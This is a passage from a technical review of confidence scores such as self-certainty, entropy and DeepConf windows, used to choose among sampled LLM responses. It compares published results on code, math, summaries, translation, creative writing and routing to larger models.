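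Their main result is that the best of these rules beat a strict majority vote by 19 to 52 points. But the strict vote excludes any program that fails on one generated input, and it did worse than taking the first program with valid syntax. The best rule on MBPP+ scored from 1.4 points worse to 0.6 points better than that first program, which was already right at least 91% of the time there, so selection could improve the results only slightly. LiveCodeBench is much harder for small models, which probably explains why Launer and colleagues found a larger gain.

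Jiang, Yi and Zhu also tried voting on the code itself, after standardizing variable names and removing documentation. In three tests on HumanEval+, this vote scored between 90.9% and 95.7%, while the strict vote on outputs scored between 51.8% and 75.0%. So short programs match more often than a comparison of their raw text would show. Voting on the code never beat taking the first valid program.

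Agreement between programs can also show when not to answer. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) groups programs by behavior and uses the largest group's share as a confidence score. On LiveCodeBench, returning a program only when this score was high enough cut the error rate among returned programs from about 65% to under 2%. A stricter threshold eliminated the errors but left only 15.6% of the problems solved.

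None of these papers compares self-certainty with running the programs. When running them is safe and takes little compute, there is stronger evidence for comparing their outputs than for using self-certainty, at least on hard problems. Self-certainty can still be used when a program needs a database, special hardware or permissions that the test environment lacks.

### Comparing meaning

Unlike code, most text can't be run, but a program can measure how similar two responses are. One way is to compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a different paper with the same short title, scores each response by its average similarity to the others. Launer and colleagues tried this on LiveCodeBench with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. It raised accuracy from 37.7%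 to 48.1%, while a method that groups programs by their outputs reached 52.7%.

The Radial Consensus Score of Nguyen and colleagues works in a similar way. It turns each final answer into an embedding $u_i$ of length 1, averages the embeddings to find a center, and picks the answer closest to it:

$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i u_i, \qquad \hat{\imath} = \arg\min_i \lVert u_i - c \rVert$$

The weights $p_i$ add up to 1. They can be equal, or they can depend on how often an answer appears or on the probability the model assigned to the response. Because every embedding has length 1, the answer closest to the center also has the highest weighted average similarity to all the answers. With equal weights, this method therefore picks the same answer as average similarity.

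Nguyen and colleagues compared their score directly with self-certainty, but they applied self-certainty through Borda voting. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, with ten samples per question.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 53.8% | 58.3% |
| Majority vote | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Borda voting with self-certainty | 51.1% | 54.7% |
| Radial Consensus Score, equal weights | 57.0% | 56.7% |
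| Radial Consensus Score, probability weights | 55.9% | 60.2% |

With equal weights, the Radial Consensus Score beat Borda voting by 5.9 points on one model and 2.0 on the other. The gain can't come only from recognizing that differently worded answers mean the same thing, because on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers, the Qwen model's score rose from 53.3% with Borda voting to 65.8%. Nguyen and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and kept empty and garbled responses, so stricter answer extraction might have improved voting just as much. All five benchmarks have short final answers, so the comparison doesn't cover long text.

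This method may work less well on long text. When Nguyen and colleagues embedded the whole response instead of just the final answer, accuracy fell. They attribute this to responses sharing so much text that their embeddings become hard to tell apart. An essay has no short final answer to embed instead. The method also relies on good answers resembling each other, so it can miss a good response that is unlike the rest.

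### Summaries and translation

Tests can check a program, and proof-checking software can check a formal proof. Summaries and translations are only partly checkable. They can contain definite errors, such as a wrong name, but two versions without errors can still differ in quality.

*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) appears to contain the only published comparison that includes self-certainty as a way to choose summaries. The paper's own method, also called ModeX, measures how many words and short phrases each pair of responses shares, finds the main group of similar responses, and returns the response most similar to the rest of that group. Choi and Li had models write 16 summaries of each of 300 news articles. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure overlap with a reference summary, and accuracy on 300 MATH-500 questions.

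| Method | Summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | Summaries, Llama-3.1-8B | Math, Qwen2.5-7B | Math, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single response | 20.17 | 21.30 | 70.98% | 38.75% |
| Lowest perplexity | 21.06 | 21.88 | 78.00% | 48.00% |
| Listed as self-certainty | 19.32 | 20.06 | 67.00% | 27.33% |
| ModeX | 21.06 | 22.70 | 78.00% | 49.33% |

By these figures, choosing by self-certainty is worse than choosing at random on both summaries and math. But the math results are a reason to doubt that this is the same score Kang and colleagues used. With the same Llama model, they gained five to eight points on MATH over taking the first answer, whereas here the loss is 11 points.

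Choi and Li describe the baseline as choosing the response with the "lowest negative log likelihood". If they averaged this over tokens, the baseline would pick the same response as lowest perplexity, but perplexity has its own row with different results. Summing it instead would favor short responses. A reversed sign, like those in the two formulas discussed earlier, could also produce results worse than chance. The Qwen results for perplexity and ModeX are identical on all four summary measures and on math, which looks like a copying error. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence about self-certainty on summaries.

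*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) uses token probability and entropy, two scores related to self-certainty, as baselines for finding wrongly translated words, because they were the best methods on its dataset that need no labeled training data. So a model's probabilities carry some information about translation errors. But finding a wrong word within one translation is a different task from choosing the best of several translations.

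Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared training models to prefer low-entropy responses with training them to prefer responses similar to the others. On German-to-English translation, the entropy method raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 6.35 to 10.52 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, but reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 20.22 to zero. Training on similarity improved both models, to 8.71 and 20.76. The larger model's collapse doesn't show that entropy would choose badly among existing translations, because training can push a model toward ever more extreme outputs and choosing among its existing responses can't.

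### Stories and other matters of taste

A request for a story or a poem may have no correct response that a confidence score could help select. Such scores may also favor dull writing, because clichés are easy to predict and a model's distributions are likely to be sharply peaked while it writes them. In a math solution, by contrast, the most predictable next step is often the right one.

Some evidence supports this worry. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the beginnings of published short stories and compared each writer's next sentence with the model's. The average negative log-probability the models assigned was about two to four times as high for the writers' sentences as for their own. A model trained on expert judgments of writing also scored less predictable text slightly higher. The average correlation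 between unpredictability and score was 0.07 for the writers' sentences and 0.11 for the models'.

These correlations are consistent across models but very small. Sui also scored each sentence together with the story before it, in passages of 150 to 400 words, so most of each score probably reflects text the model didn't write. The correlations also come from comparing sentences at different points in different stories, whereas best-of-N involves choosing the best of several continuations of the same story.

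*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern. A language model gave lower ratings to text with higher perplexity on all 11 qualities tested, including originality, though the relationship was weak for creativity and surprise. But the same model computed the perplexity, so it may rate text higher when it resembles what the model would have written, and human readers might rate the text differently.

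*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) includes a small study of stories that readers preferred over alternatives. Tokens that a model gave a higher probability were more likely to come next in the preferred story. This shows that the model's probabilities are informative about good fiction, but it does not show that the more predictable of two stories is better.

A score based on the shape of the distribution might be less biased toward predictable text than perplexity. In *Confidence, Not Perplexity*, Parupudi (2025) tested one that multiplies the chosen token's probability by the standard deviation of the top three probabilities. For each of 99 creative prompts, GPT-4o mini wrote one response at temperature 0.1 and another at 1.1. Perplexity never favored the high-temperature response, while the new score favored it for 19% of the prompts. Parupudi presents this as a reduction in bias, but the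 new score still favored the more predictable response about four times out of five. Nobody judged which responses were better, so the test doesn't show how often either score favored the worse one.

Self-certainty might behave differently from both scores, because it barely falls when there are many good ways to continue. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives almost all its probability to one word at one point in a story, and divides it equally among 100 words at another. If every other token has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³ in both cases, entropy rises from almost zero to 4.6, but self-certainty falls by only about 0.02.

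Researchers don't appear to have tested this on real stories, or tested self-certainty for choosing translations, dialogue or long factual answers. In a direct test on stories, a model would write several, and readers would compare the one with the highest self-certainty with one picked at random.

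## Telling hard questions from wrong answers

A confidence score can be used to predict which questions a model will get right, or to pick out the right response from several to the same question. A score may be good for one use and useless for the other. Self-certainty ranks questions fairly well, but for some models it ranks responses to the same question barely better than chance.

Within-question discrimination is the ability to rank right responses to a question above wrong ones. Cross-question discrimination is the ability to separate questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong.

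### How one figure can hide the difference

Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. The model gets the easy question right nine times, and all ten responses score 1. It gets the hard question right once, and all ten responses score 0.

The ten right and ten wrong responses make 100 pairs of one right and one wrong response. The right response scores higher in 81 pairs and lower in one. The other 18 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.9. But all ten responses to a question have the same score, so the AUROC within each question is 0.5, and best-of-N would pick at random.

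The score is still useful for deciding which answers to trust. Of the responses that score 1, 90% are right, compared with 50% of all 20 responses.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking within questions either. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four confidence scores, and models' ratings of their own responses as 0 or 1 had the lowest calibration error, 0.005. But in pairs of a right and a wrong response to the same question, the right one got the higher rating only 52.2% of the time, and weighting votes by these ratings saved only 10% of the samples. P(True) had a larger calibration error, 0.030, but it scored the right response higher 62.3% of the time, and weighting votes by it saved 46% of the samples.

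### Measuring both on the same responses

Zhou and colleagues measured both abilities on the five models and three benchmarks from their voting tests. They collected 512 responses from each model to each of the 258 questions. To measure within-question discrimination, they computed an AUROC for each question that had both right and wrong responses, then averaged these values over questions.

For cross-question discrimination, they compared pairs of questions using an index like the AUROC:

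$$\Pr\left(\bar{S}_q > \bar{S}_{q'} \mid \hat{r}_q > \hat{r}_{q'}\right)$$

Here $\bar{S}_q$ is the average score of the responses to question $q$, and $\hat{r}_q$ is the share of them that are right. The index is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher accuracy also has the higher average score. Ties in the score count as half, so guessing again gives 0.5.

The table shows the results for the top-20 version of self-certainty, with the three datasets weighted equally.

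| Model | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question index | Cross-question index, mixed results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.672 | 0.752 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.729 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.740 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.573 | 0.728 | 0.491 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.662 | 0.619 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.733 | 0.661 |

Ranking this weak within questions helps explain why picking the most self-certain of 256 traces was less accurate than voting.

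The logit gap did about as well as self-certainty, averaging 0.615 within questions and 0.740 across them. Negative entropy did worse, averaging 0.532 and 0.664, as did maximum log-probability, at 0.528 and 0.659. On Gemma 4-E4B, however, negative entropy did slightly better than self-certainty within questions. On the two Qwen models, it was no better than guessing within questions, at 0.499 and 0.502.

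This is some of the best evidence for giving unlikely tokens equal weight. For the Qwen models, the probabilities of unlikely tokens seem to contain information about correctness that entropy misses.

### How large the difference really is

The cross-question index was higher than the within-question AUROC in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score. But the two figures aren't directly comparable. The index uses averages over hundreds of responses, which are much less noisy than the score of one response. It also includes questions the model always or never got right, which the within-question figure has to leave out.

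To deal with the averaging, Zhou and colleagues went back to single responses. They pooled all the responses from a model to a dataset and split the pairs of a right and a wrong response into those from the same question and those from different questions. The pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the two groups:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda A_{\text{same}} + (1 - \lambda) A_{\text{diff}}$$

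$\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both responses answer the same question. For self-certainty, $A_{\text{same}}$ averaged 0.584 and $A_{\text{diff}}$ 0.799, so the difference isn't just a result of averaging. The pooled AUROC was 0.797, close to $A_{\text{diff}}$, because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. A pooled AUROC near 0.8 is therefore almost no evidence of how useful a score is for choosing among responses to one question.

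Keeping only the questions with both right and wrong responses made much more difference. This left 865 of the 1,290 combinations of model and question. Self-certainty's cross-question index fell from 0.733 to 0.661, while the within-question AUROC stayed at 0.615. The remaining difference of 0.046 has a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.105, so it could be due to chance. For Gemma 4-26B, the index fell to 0.491, but the interval is very wide.

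Much of self-certainty's success at ranking questions therefore depends on questions the model always or never gets right. This is useful because such questions are common in practice. But self-certainty may rank the questions the model gets right only some of the time nearly as poorly as it ranks responses.

### Predicting success without reading the response

Differences in problem difficulty alone can produce a high pooled AUROC. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, scored each of 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 responses by how often the model's other responses to the same problem were right. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other response. The score doesn't depend on the response being judged, yet its AUROC was 0.873.

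Bulut also tested a probe based on the model's internal state, using 256 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to each of 128 MATH problems. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. But on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong responses to compare, its AUROC within problems was 0.496, no better than guessing.

This is indirect evidence about self-certainty, because a probe isn't a score computed from token probabilities. But the same problem affects any score that researchers test on one response per question. No two responses then share a question, so $\lambda$ is zero and the AUROC can't measure within-question discrimination.

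### Self-certainty as a measure of difficulty

Kang and colleagues had already found that self-certainty generally falls as questions get harder. They averaged it over 64 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each question in the MATH test set, which has difficulty levels from 1 to 5. The average fell for both right and wrong responses, so the trend isn't simply a result of harder levels having more wrong responses. They suggest using self-certainty to estimate difficulty, instead of training a classifier, when deciding how much computation to use on a question.

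The trend is small compared with the differences between individual responses. The plot's axis runs only from 16.4 to 17.8 for all five levels, while the six responses to the glasses question ranged from 15.87 to 17.13. The average score of many responses may therefore be a reasonable guide to difficulty, but a single response's score is a poor one. A fixed cutoff could also reject a right answer to a hard question and accept a wrong answer to an easy one.

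People assigned the difficulty levels in MATH, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the same model answered correctly. A question may also be hard for one model and easy for most others. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether signals from one model predict how many other models get a problem wrong. They used eight models and two sets of 500 competition math problems.

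| Signal from one model | Rank correlation, E2H-AMC | Rank correlation, HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Response length | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Disagreement among sampled answers | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Among problems the model got right, the correlation for entropy fell to about 0.14, while the correlation for response length stayed near 0.5. Bao and colleagues didn't test self-certainty, which might do better than entropy, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' tests. But response length is trivial to measure, so any score used to measure difficulty should have to outperform it.

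### Difficulty shows early, correctness late

Most of the information about difficulty is available near the start of a response. Self-certainty had a cross-question index of 0.717 when computed from only the first 1,000 tokens, compared with 0.733 for whole responses. Zhou and colleagues measured the logit gap at more points. Its index was 0.578 after 100 tokens, 0.691 after 500 and 0.723 after 1,000, and it rose little after that.

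Over the same 1,000 tokens, the logit gap was no better than guessing at identifying which responses to a question were right, with a within-question AUROC of 0.500. Over the last 1,000 tokens, its AUROC was 0.626, slightly better than the 0.615 for whole responses. A likely reason is that responses to one question begin similarly, by restating the problem and trying an obvious approach, and differ in quality only later.

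Early scores may add little to what can be predicted from the question alone. In a test that Bulut planned in advance, a classifier predicted whether the model would succeed, using each problem's human-rated difficulty, topic and simple text features, such as length and how many numbers it contained. Its AUROC was 0.83 with these features alone. Adding entropy and other measurements from the first 512 tokens raised this to 0.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The conclusion was the same without the human rating. But the test set had only 17 problems, so a moderate benefit is also possible.

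### Sampling by early scores and voting by late ones

Zhou and colleagues used these findings to build a method they call Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling. It uses the logit gap, partly because changing the temperature doesn't affect its rankings. The method works as follows:

1. Set a threshold for each model, using a separate set of competition math problems.
2. Sample complete traces for a question. A trace qualifies if its average logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens reaches the threshold.
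3. Stop when 32 traces have qualified, or when there are 256 traces in total.
4. Rank all the traces with valid answers, including those that didn't qualify, by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens.
5. Hold a Borda vote with $p = 1$.

If 90% of the traces for a question qualify, sampling stops after about 36. If 20% qualify, it stops after about 160, and if fewer than 12.5% do, it will usually reach the limit. Hard questions therefore tend to get more samples. The table shows average accuracy over the five models and three datasets, with token use relative to sampling 256 traces per question.

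| Number of traces | Vote | Accuracy | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Plain | 78.71% | 100% |
| 256 | Weighted by late scores | 79.71% | 100% |
| 32 | Plain | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| Set by early scores | Plain | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Set by early scores | Weighted by late scores | 79.54% | 17.6% |

The full method was 0.83 points more accurate than a plain vote over 256 traces and used 82.4% fewer tokens. But most of that reduction comes from the choice of baseline, because a plain vote gains little accuracy after the first 32 traces. Compared with a plain vote over 32 traces, setting the number of samples by early scores gained 0.17 points and used about 40% more tokens. Weighting the votes by late scores then gained another 1.10 points without using more tokens. Zhou and colleagues don't report results for late-score weighting with a fixed 32 traces, which might be almost as accurate and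 use fewer tokens.

For every model, the median number of traces was 32, so in at least half the runs every trace qualified and the early score left the number of samples unchanged. It also doesn't distinguish questions where more samples would help from those where the model's most common answer is wrong.

The benefit varied by model. Compared with a plain vote over 256 traces, the full method scored 2.1 points higher with Qwen3-32B, 1.7 higher with Gemma 4-E4B, and 0.5 lower with Gemma 4-26B. GPT-OSS-20B's score stayed level, as one might expect given its weak within-question discrimination. The thresholds ranged from 10.0 for GPT-OSS-20B to 19.0 for Qwen3-8B, so each new model would need its own.

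A method can also use disagreement among answers, without any token probabilities, to decide how many samples to draw. Adaptive-Consistency, an older method that stops once the answers agree strongly enough, reached 78.65% in the same tests with 36.3% of the tokens. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that starts with a few samples for every question, such as two, measures how much the answers disagree, and uses this to divide the rest of a fixed budget among the questions. The total compute is therefore known in advance, while the compute used by Zhou and colleagues' method depends on how many traces qualify.

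### Trusting a single response

When a system has only one response to a question, it can only compare that response's score with a threshold based on other questions. If the score is below the threshold, the system can decline to answer or send the question to another model. Pooled AUROC is the relevant measure for this use, and for self-certainty it ranged from 0.680 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.862 for Qwen3-8B. Sampling a second response from the same model and keeping the more self-certain one would probably help less, because that depends on how well self-certainty separates right from wrong answers to the same question.

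Self-certainty isn't a probability of being right, so setting the threshold requires some responses that people or programs have already marked as right or wrong. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a system that divides uncalibrated scores into levels and learns from experience how often responses at each level are right. This works even if higher levels aren't always more accurate.

*RouteNLP* (2026) uses a similar uncertainty score, the average of one minus the probability of each sampled token, and sets its thresholds using 500 examples per task and model. The system accepts responses that score below the threshold. It aims to accept a bad response on at most 5% of queries, and the measured rate was 4.2%. But the threshold is set so that about 95% of good responses fall below it, which doesn't limit how many bad ones do. If the score were useless, about 95% of bad responses would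 pass too, so the low measured rate must depend on how well the score works and how rarely the model fails. *RouteNLP* also warns that its guarantee may not hold if new queries differ from the examples.

### Sending a question to a larger model

Passing a question to a larger model helps only if the small model is wrong and the larger one is right. Easy questions don't need the larger model, and both models fail on the hardest ones. Passing on the most difficult questions first, even with a perfect measure of difficulty, would therefore start with questions the larger model also gets wrong.

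Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested this on 250 GSM8K questions using Gemma-3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Both models were wrong on 43% of the questions. The table gives the AUROC of three signals for predicting when the small model is wrong and when passing the question to the large model would correct the answer.

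| Signal | Small model is wrong | Small model is wrong and large model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.647 | 0.648 |
| Disagreement among ten answers | 0.871 | 0.734 |
| Number of steps in the reference solution | 0.649 | 0.522 |

Average log-probability was no better at finding the small model's errors than counting the steps in the reference solution. Disagreement among answers was much better. A system that used it to choose which 56% of the questions to send to the large model reached 52.8% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for always using the large model. The system did better because it kept the small model's right answers to some questions that the large model would have gotten wrong.

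Measuring disagreement requires several samples for every question, though. If a response costs 1 unit from the small model and 12 from the large one, drawing ten samples from the small model and passing 56% of the questions to the large model costs an average of 16.7 units per question, compared with 12 for always using the large model. With a score from a single response, the same policy would cost only 7.7. Pishehvar and colleagues found that five samples were almost as informative as ten and made the method slightly cheaper than always using the large model.

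Token probabilities can fail completely at this task. Pishehvar and colleagues found that average log-probability did worse than guessing on synthetic arithmetic problems. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that right and wrong answers from small models had the same near-zero average entropy, so no threshold could separate them.

Scores based on output probabilities seem to work better on short factual answers than on long math solutions. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two 3-billion-parameter models on 200 TriviaQA questions each. Token margin, which is based on the difference between the most likely tokens, had an AUROC of 0.718 for the Llama model and 0.887 for the Qwen model. Disagreement in meaning among several sampled answers did about as well, with 0.691 and 0.892. A trivia answer is a few tokens long, so nearly every token the score covers is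 part of the answer. In a long math solution, most tokens are reasoning and formatting, which may hide any doubt about the answer itself.

None of these tests of passing questions to a larger model included self-certainty. Self-certainty did better than entropy in Zhou and colleagues' pooled comparison (0.797 against 0.707), but that comparison used competition math and graduate-level science, without a larger model to pass questions to.

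## Scoring part of a response instead of all of it

Self-certainty weights every token in a response equally, so one decisive mistake can have little effect on the score of a long response. Suppose a trace of 20,000 tokens scores 17 at every position except in one stretch of 200 tokens, where the model is unsure how to proceed and the score drops to 10. The average for the whole trace is 16.93, which is 0.07 lower than it would be without the drop. The scores of the six responses to the glasses question differed by up to 1.26, so a change of 0.07 would rarely affect which trace ranks first.

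### The argument for averaging

Kang and colleagues point out that reward models typically rate a response by its worst step. They think an average can still reveal an early error, because the uncertainty carries over into later steps. An error a tenth of the way through a trace would then affect the remaining nine-tenths of the trace that goes into the average.

In the quadratic example, the flawed continuation averaged 14.49 and the sound one 17.02. The wrong factoring scored 14.98, and the next step, which correctly solves the wrongly factored equation, scored lower, at 13.91. Both steps of the sound continuation scored about 17.

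This single example doesn't entirely fit the explanation, because the gap appears at the first token, before there is any algebra in either continuation. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the score detects correct reasoning from the first few tokens. But the flawed continuation begins with "We" and the sound one with "This", so the gap may arise because the model had more ways to continue after "We".

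### Windows, low points and endings

Fu and colleagues take the opposite view, that an average can hide the local failures that matter most. Their method, DeepConf, works as follows:

1. Calculate top-K confidence at every position.
2. At each position $i$, average it over a window of the last $w$ tokens, usually 2,048:

$$G_i = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=i-w+1}^{i} C_t$$

3. Reduce the trace to one score. This can be the lowest window, the average of the lowest 10% of windows, or the average over the final 2,048 tokens.
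4. Keep only the highest-scoring traces, either the top 10% or the top 90%.
5. Hold a vote among these, weighting each trace by its score.

In the example above, the doubtful stretch lowers the lowest window's score by 0.68, about ten times as much as it lowers the overall average. A trace shorter than 2,048 tokens has only one window, so its lowest window score is the same as its overall average. The method is therefore meant for models that reason at length.

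Fu and colleagues noticed that confidence drops sharply around words such as "wait" and "however", and they think these drops lead to later errors. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, measured the drops in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In right and wrong traces alike, confidence fell at the word and recovered over about 50 tokens in the same pattern, so a single drop is weak evidence of an error. Wrong traces on MATH500 did have slightly more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 in right traces.

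### Filtering before the vote

Fu and colleagues tested five models on four math competitions, and three of those models on GPQA-Diamond as well. They generated 4,096 traces per question, drew 512 of them for each vote, and averaged the results over 64 draws. The table compares a plain vote over all 512 traces with votes among the top 10%, about 51 traces, as ranked by each of three scores. DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3-8B model that DeepSeek trained on outputs from R1. HMMT is another competition for high-school students.

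| Model and benchmark | Plain vote | Top 10% by whole-trace average | Top 10% by lowest window | Top 10% by final 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 88.6% | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 84.3% | 79.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 74.0% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 93.2% | 90.1% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
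| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 80.3% | 92.0% | 88.9% |
| Average of all 23 combinations | 83.0% | 83.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from discarding traces. When Fu and colleagues kept all 512 traces and weighted their votes by any of these scores, average accuracy was between 83.0% and 83.2%. As with adding up self-certainty scores, the weights are too similar to change the winning answer often.

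The best-known result is GPT-OSS-120B's 99.9% on AIME 2025, which is less than one question better than the plain vote. Repeating the draws 64 times removes most of the chance variation in which traces the vote includes, but it can't make up for having only about 30 questions per competition.

Filtering by the plain average gives well over half of the gain from filtering by the lowest window. The rest of the gain comes from one row of the table, GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT 2025, where the plain average loses 12.6 points and the lowest window loses 0.9. Over the other 22 combinations, both methods average 84.1%. The lowest window may be better at avoiding large losses, but one model on one competition is weak evidence for that.

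In Fu and colleagues' tests, average accuracy with the strict filter rose from 83.5% with windows of 512 tokens to 84.0% with 1,024 and 84.4% with 2,048. We would expect the opposite if brief lapses were what mattered, because a lapse takes up more of a short window. Mallappa found that shorter windows were better at ranking answers to the same question on MATH500, but not on GSM8K.

### When strict filtering hurts

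Keeping the top 10% of responses by lowest window improved accuracy in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and math competition, by up to 9.4 points, and reduced it in the other eight, by up to 4.7. The average gain was 1.2 points. Keeping the top 90% was much safer, with changes between −0.2 and +0.7 points, but the average gain was only 0.2.

Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to questions where the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer. Suppose 300 of 512 traces are right, but 30 of the 51 most confident ones give the same wrong answer. Keeping only those 51 traces changes the result of the vote from right to wrong.

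The best share of traces to keep also varies. For Qwen3-32B on HMMT 2025, keeping 25% gave a best accuracy of 67.3%, while keeping 10% gave 64.4%. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, keeping 90% was best. Someone with a new model or task would need questions with known answers to choose the share.

Filtering a smaller pool leaves fewer votes. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) applied DeepConf's scores to pools of 128 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Keeping the top 10% left about 13 votes per question and lowered accuracy by one to two points on GSM8K and MATH. On science and math questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, accuracy fell by at least seven points from the plain vote's 81.7%. Keeping the top 90% barely changed accuracy.

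Liu and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict whether a trace is correct from its sequence of confidence values alone. Weighting votes by its predictions raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points over the plain vote, about one or two of the 300 test questions in each set. Unlike DeepConf, the network must be trained on responses already marked right or wrong.

### Stopping weak traces before they finish

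As a trace gets longer, the score of its lowest window can fall but not rise. Once that score drops below the filter's threshold, the trace can no longer pass, so the software can stop generating it. With a plain average, later text could still bring the trace back above the threshold. Because the lowest score can't rise, longer traces also tend to score lower, so DeepConf's scores may partly reflect length.

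The version of DeepConf that stops traces sets a new threshold for each question:

1. Generate 16 complete traces and find the lowest window in each.
2. Set the threshold at the level that the top 10% of these traces reach (DeepConf-low) or the top 90% (DeepConf-high).
3. Generate more traces, stopping any whose current window falls below the threshold. Stopped traces don't vote.
4. Finish when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote or the number of traces reaches a limit, such as 512.

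With 16 traces, DeepConf-low's threshold is roughly the score of the second- or third-best trace, so most new traces score below it. Setting the threshold doesn't require known answers because it depends only on the model's other attempts at the same question.

The table shows accuracy with a limit of 512 traces. The figures in brackets are the reductions in tokens compared with generating all 512 in full.

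| Model and benchmark | Plain vote | DeepConf-high | DeepConf-low |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% (59%) | 92.5% (78%) |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 70.0% (24%) | 77.6% (64%) |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 82.8% (28%) | 78.1% (53%) |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 84.8% | 86.4% (56%) | 89.5% (67%) |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 72.2% | 72.9% (44%) | 73.0% (57%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 96.7% | 96.7% (45%) | 95.7% (80%) |
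| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0% (56%) | 97.9% (85%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0% (32%) | 92.0% (76%) |

Much of this reduction comes from ending the vote once the answers agree rather than from stopping weak traces. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping traces under the strict threshold cut token use by 30%, and ending the vote early raised the reduction to 67%. Under the lenient threshold of DeepConf-high, the total reduction was 56%, and stopping traces contributed only about 3 percentage points of it. A plain vote could also end when enough answers agree, as Adaptive-Consistency does, but Fu and colleagues compare DeepConf only with votes of a fixed size.

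The baseline, a vote over 512 traces, also uses many tokens, so it is fairer to compare how many tokens each method needs to reach the same accuracy. On DeepSeek-8B, DeepConf-low needed 63% fewer tokens than a plain vote, and DeepConf-high needed 48% fewer. But in eight of the 20 combinations of model and math competition, DeepConf-low did not match the plain vote's accuracy with fewer tokens at any of the limits tested.

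### Smaller budgets and waiting time

With a limit of 32 traces, setting the threshold uses half of them, which leaves less to save. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, tested DeepConf-low with 64 traces on three models and five sets of questions covering math, science, code and logic. DeepConf-low used 24% to 49% fewer tokens than a plain vote. It was more accurate in seven of the 15 comparisons and less accurate in eight, and its accuracy averaged 0.3 points higher.

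Although DeepConf generated fewer tokens, it took longer than the plain vote in six of the 15 comparisons. For example, with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on EquiBench, a test of whether two programs are equivalent, DeepConf took 324 seconds per question and the plain vote took 237. This is probably because DeepConf has to finish its first 16 traces before it can start the rest, whereas a plain vote can generate all 64 together.

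DeepConf saves the most time when long traces fill the graphics processor's memory and other traces have to wait. With DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025, the plain vote spent 1,526 seconds waiting and 1,256 seconds generating text. DeepConf spent 263 seconds waiting and 1,406 seconds generating, so all of the time saved was waiting time.

Mallappa compared stopping weak traces with sampling fewer traces, using pools of 16 from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. With half the compute of the full pool, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy on 200 MATH500 problems, while the best stopping rule gave 88.4%. On GSM8K, the two approaches were within 0.6 points. The test used one small model and a small pool, so it doesn't contradict the savings on larger models, but it shows that those savings aren't guaranteed.

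### Choosing one step at a time

A score for part of a response can also guide what the model writes next. Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, use self-certainty to build a single response step by step:

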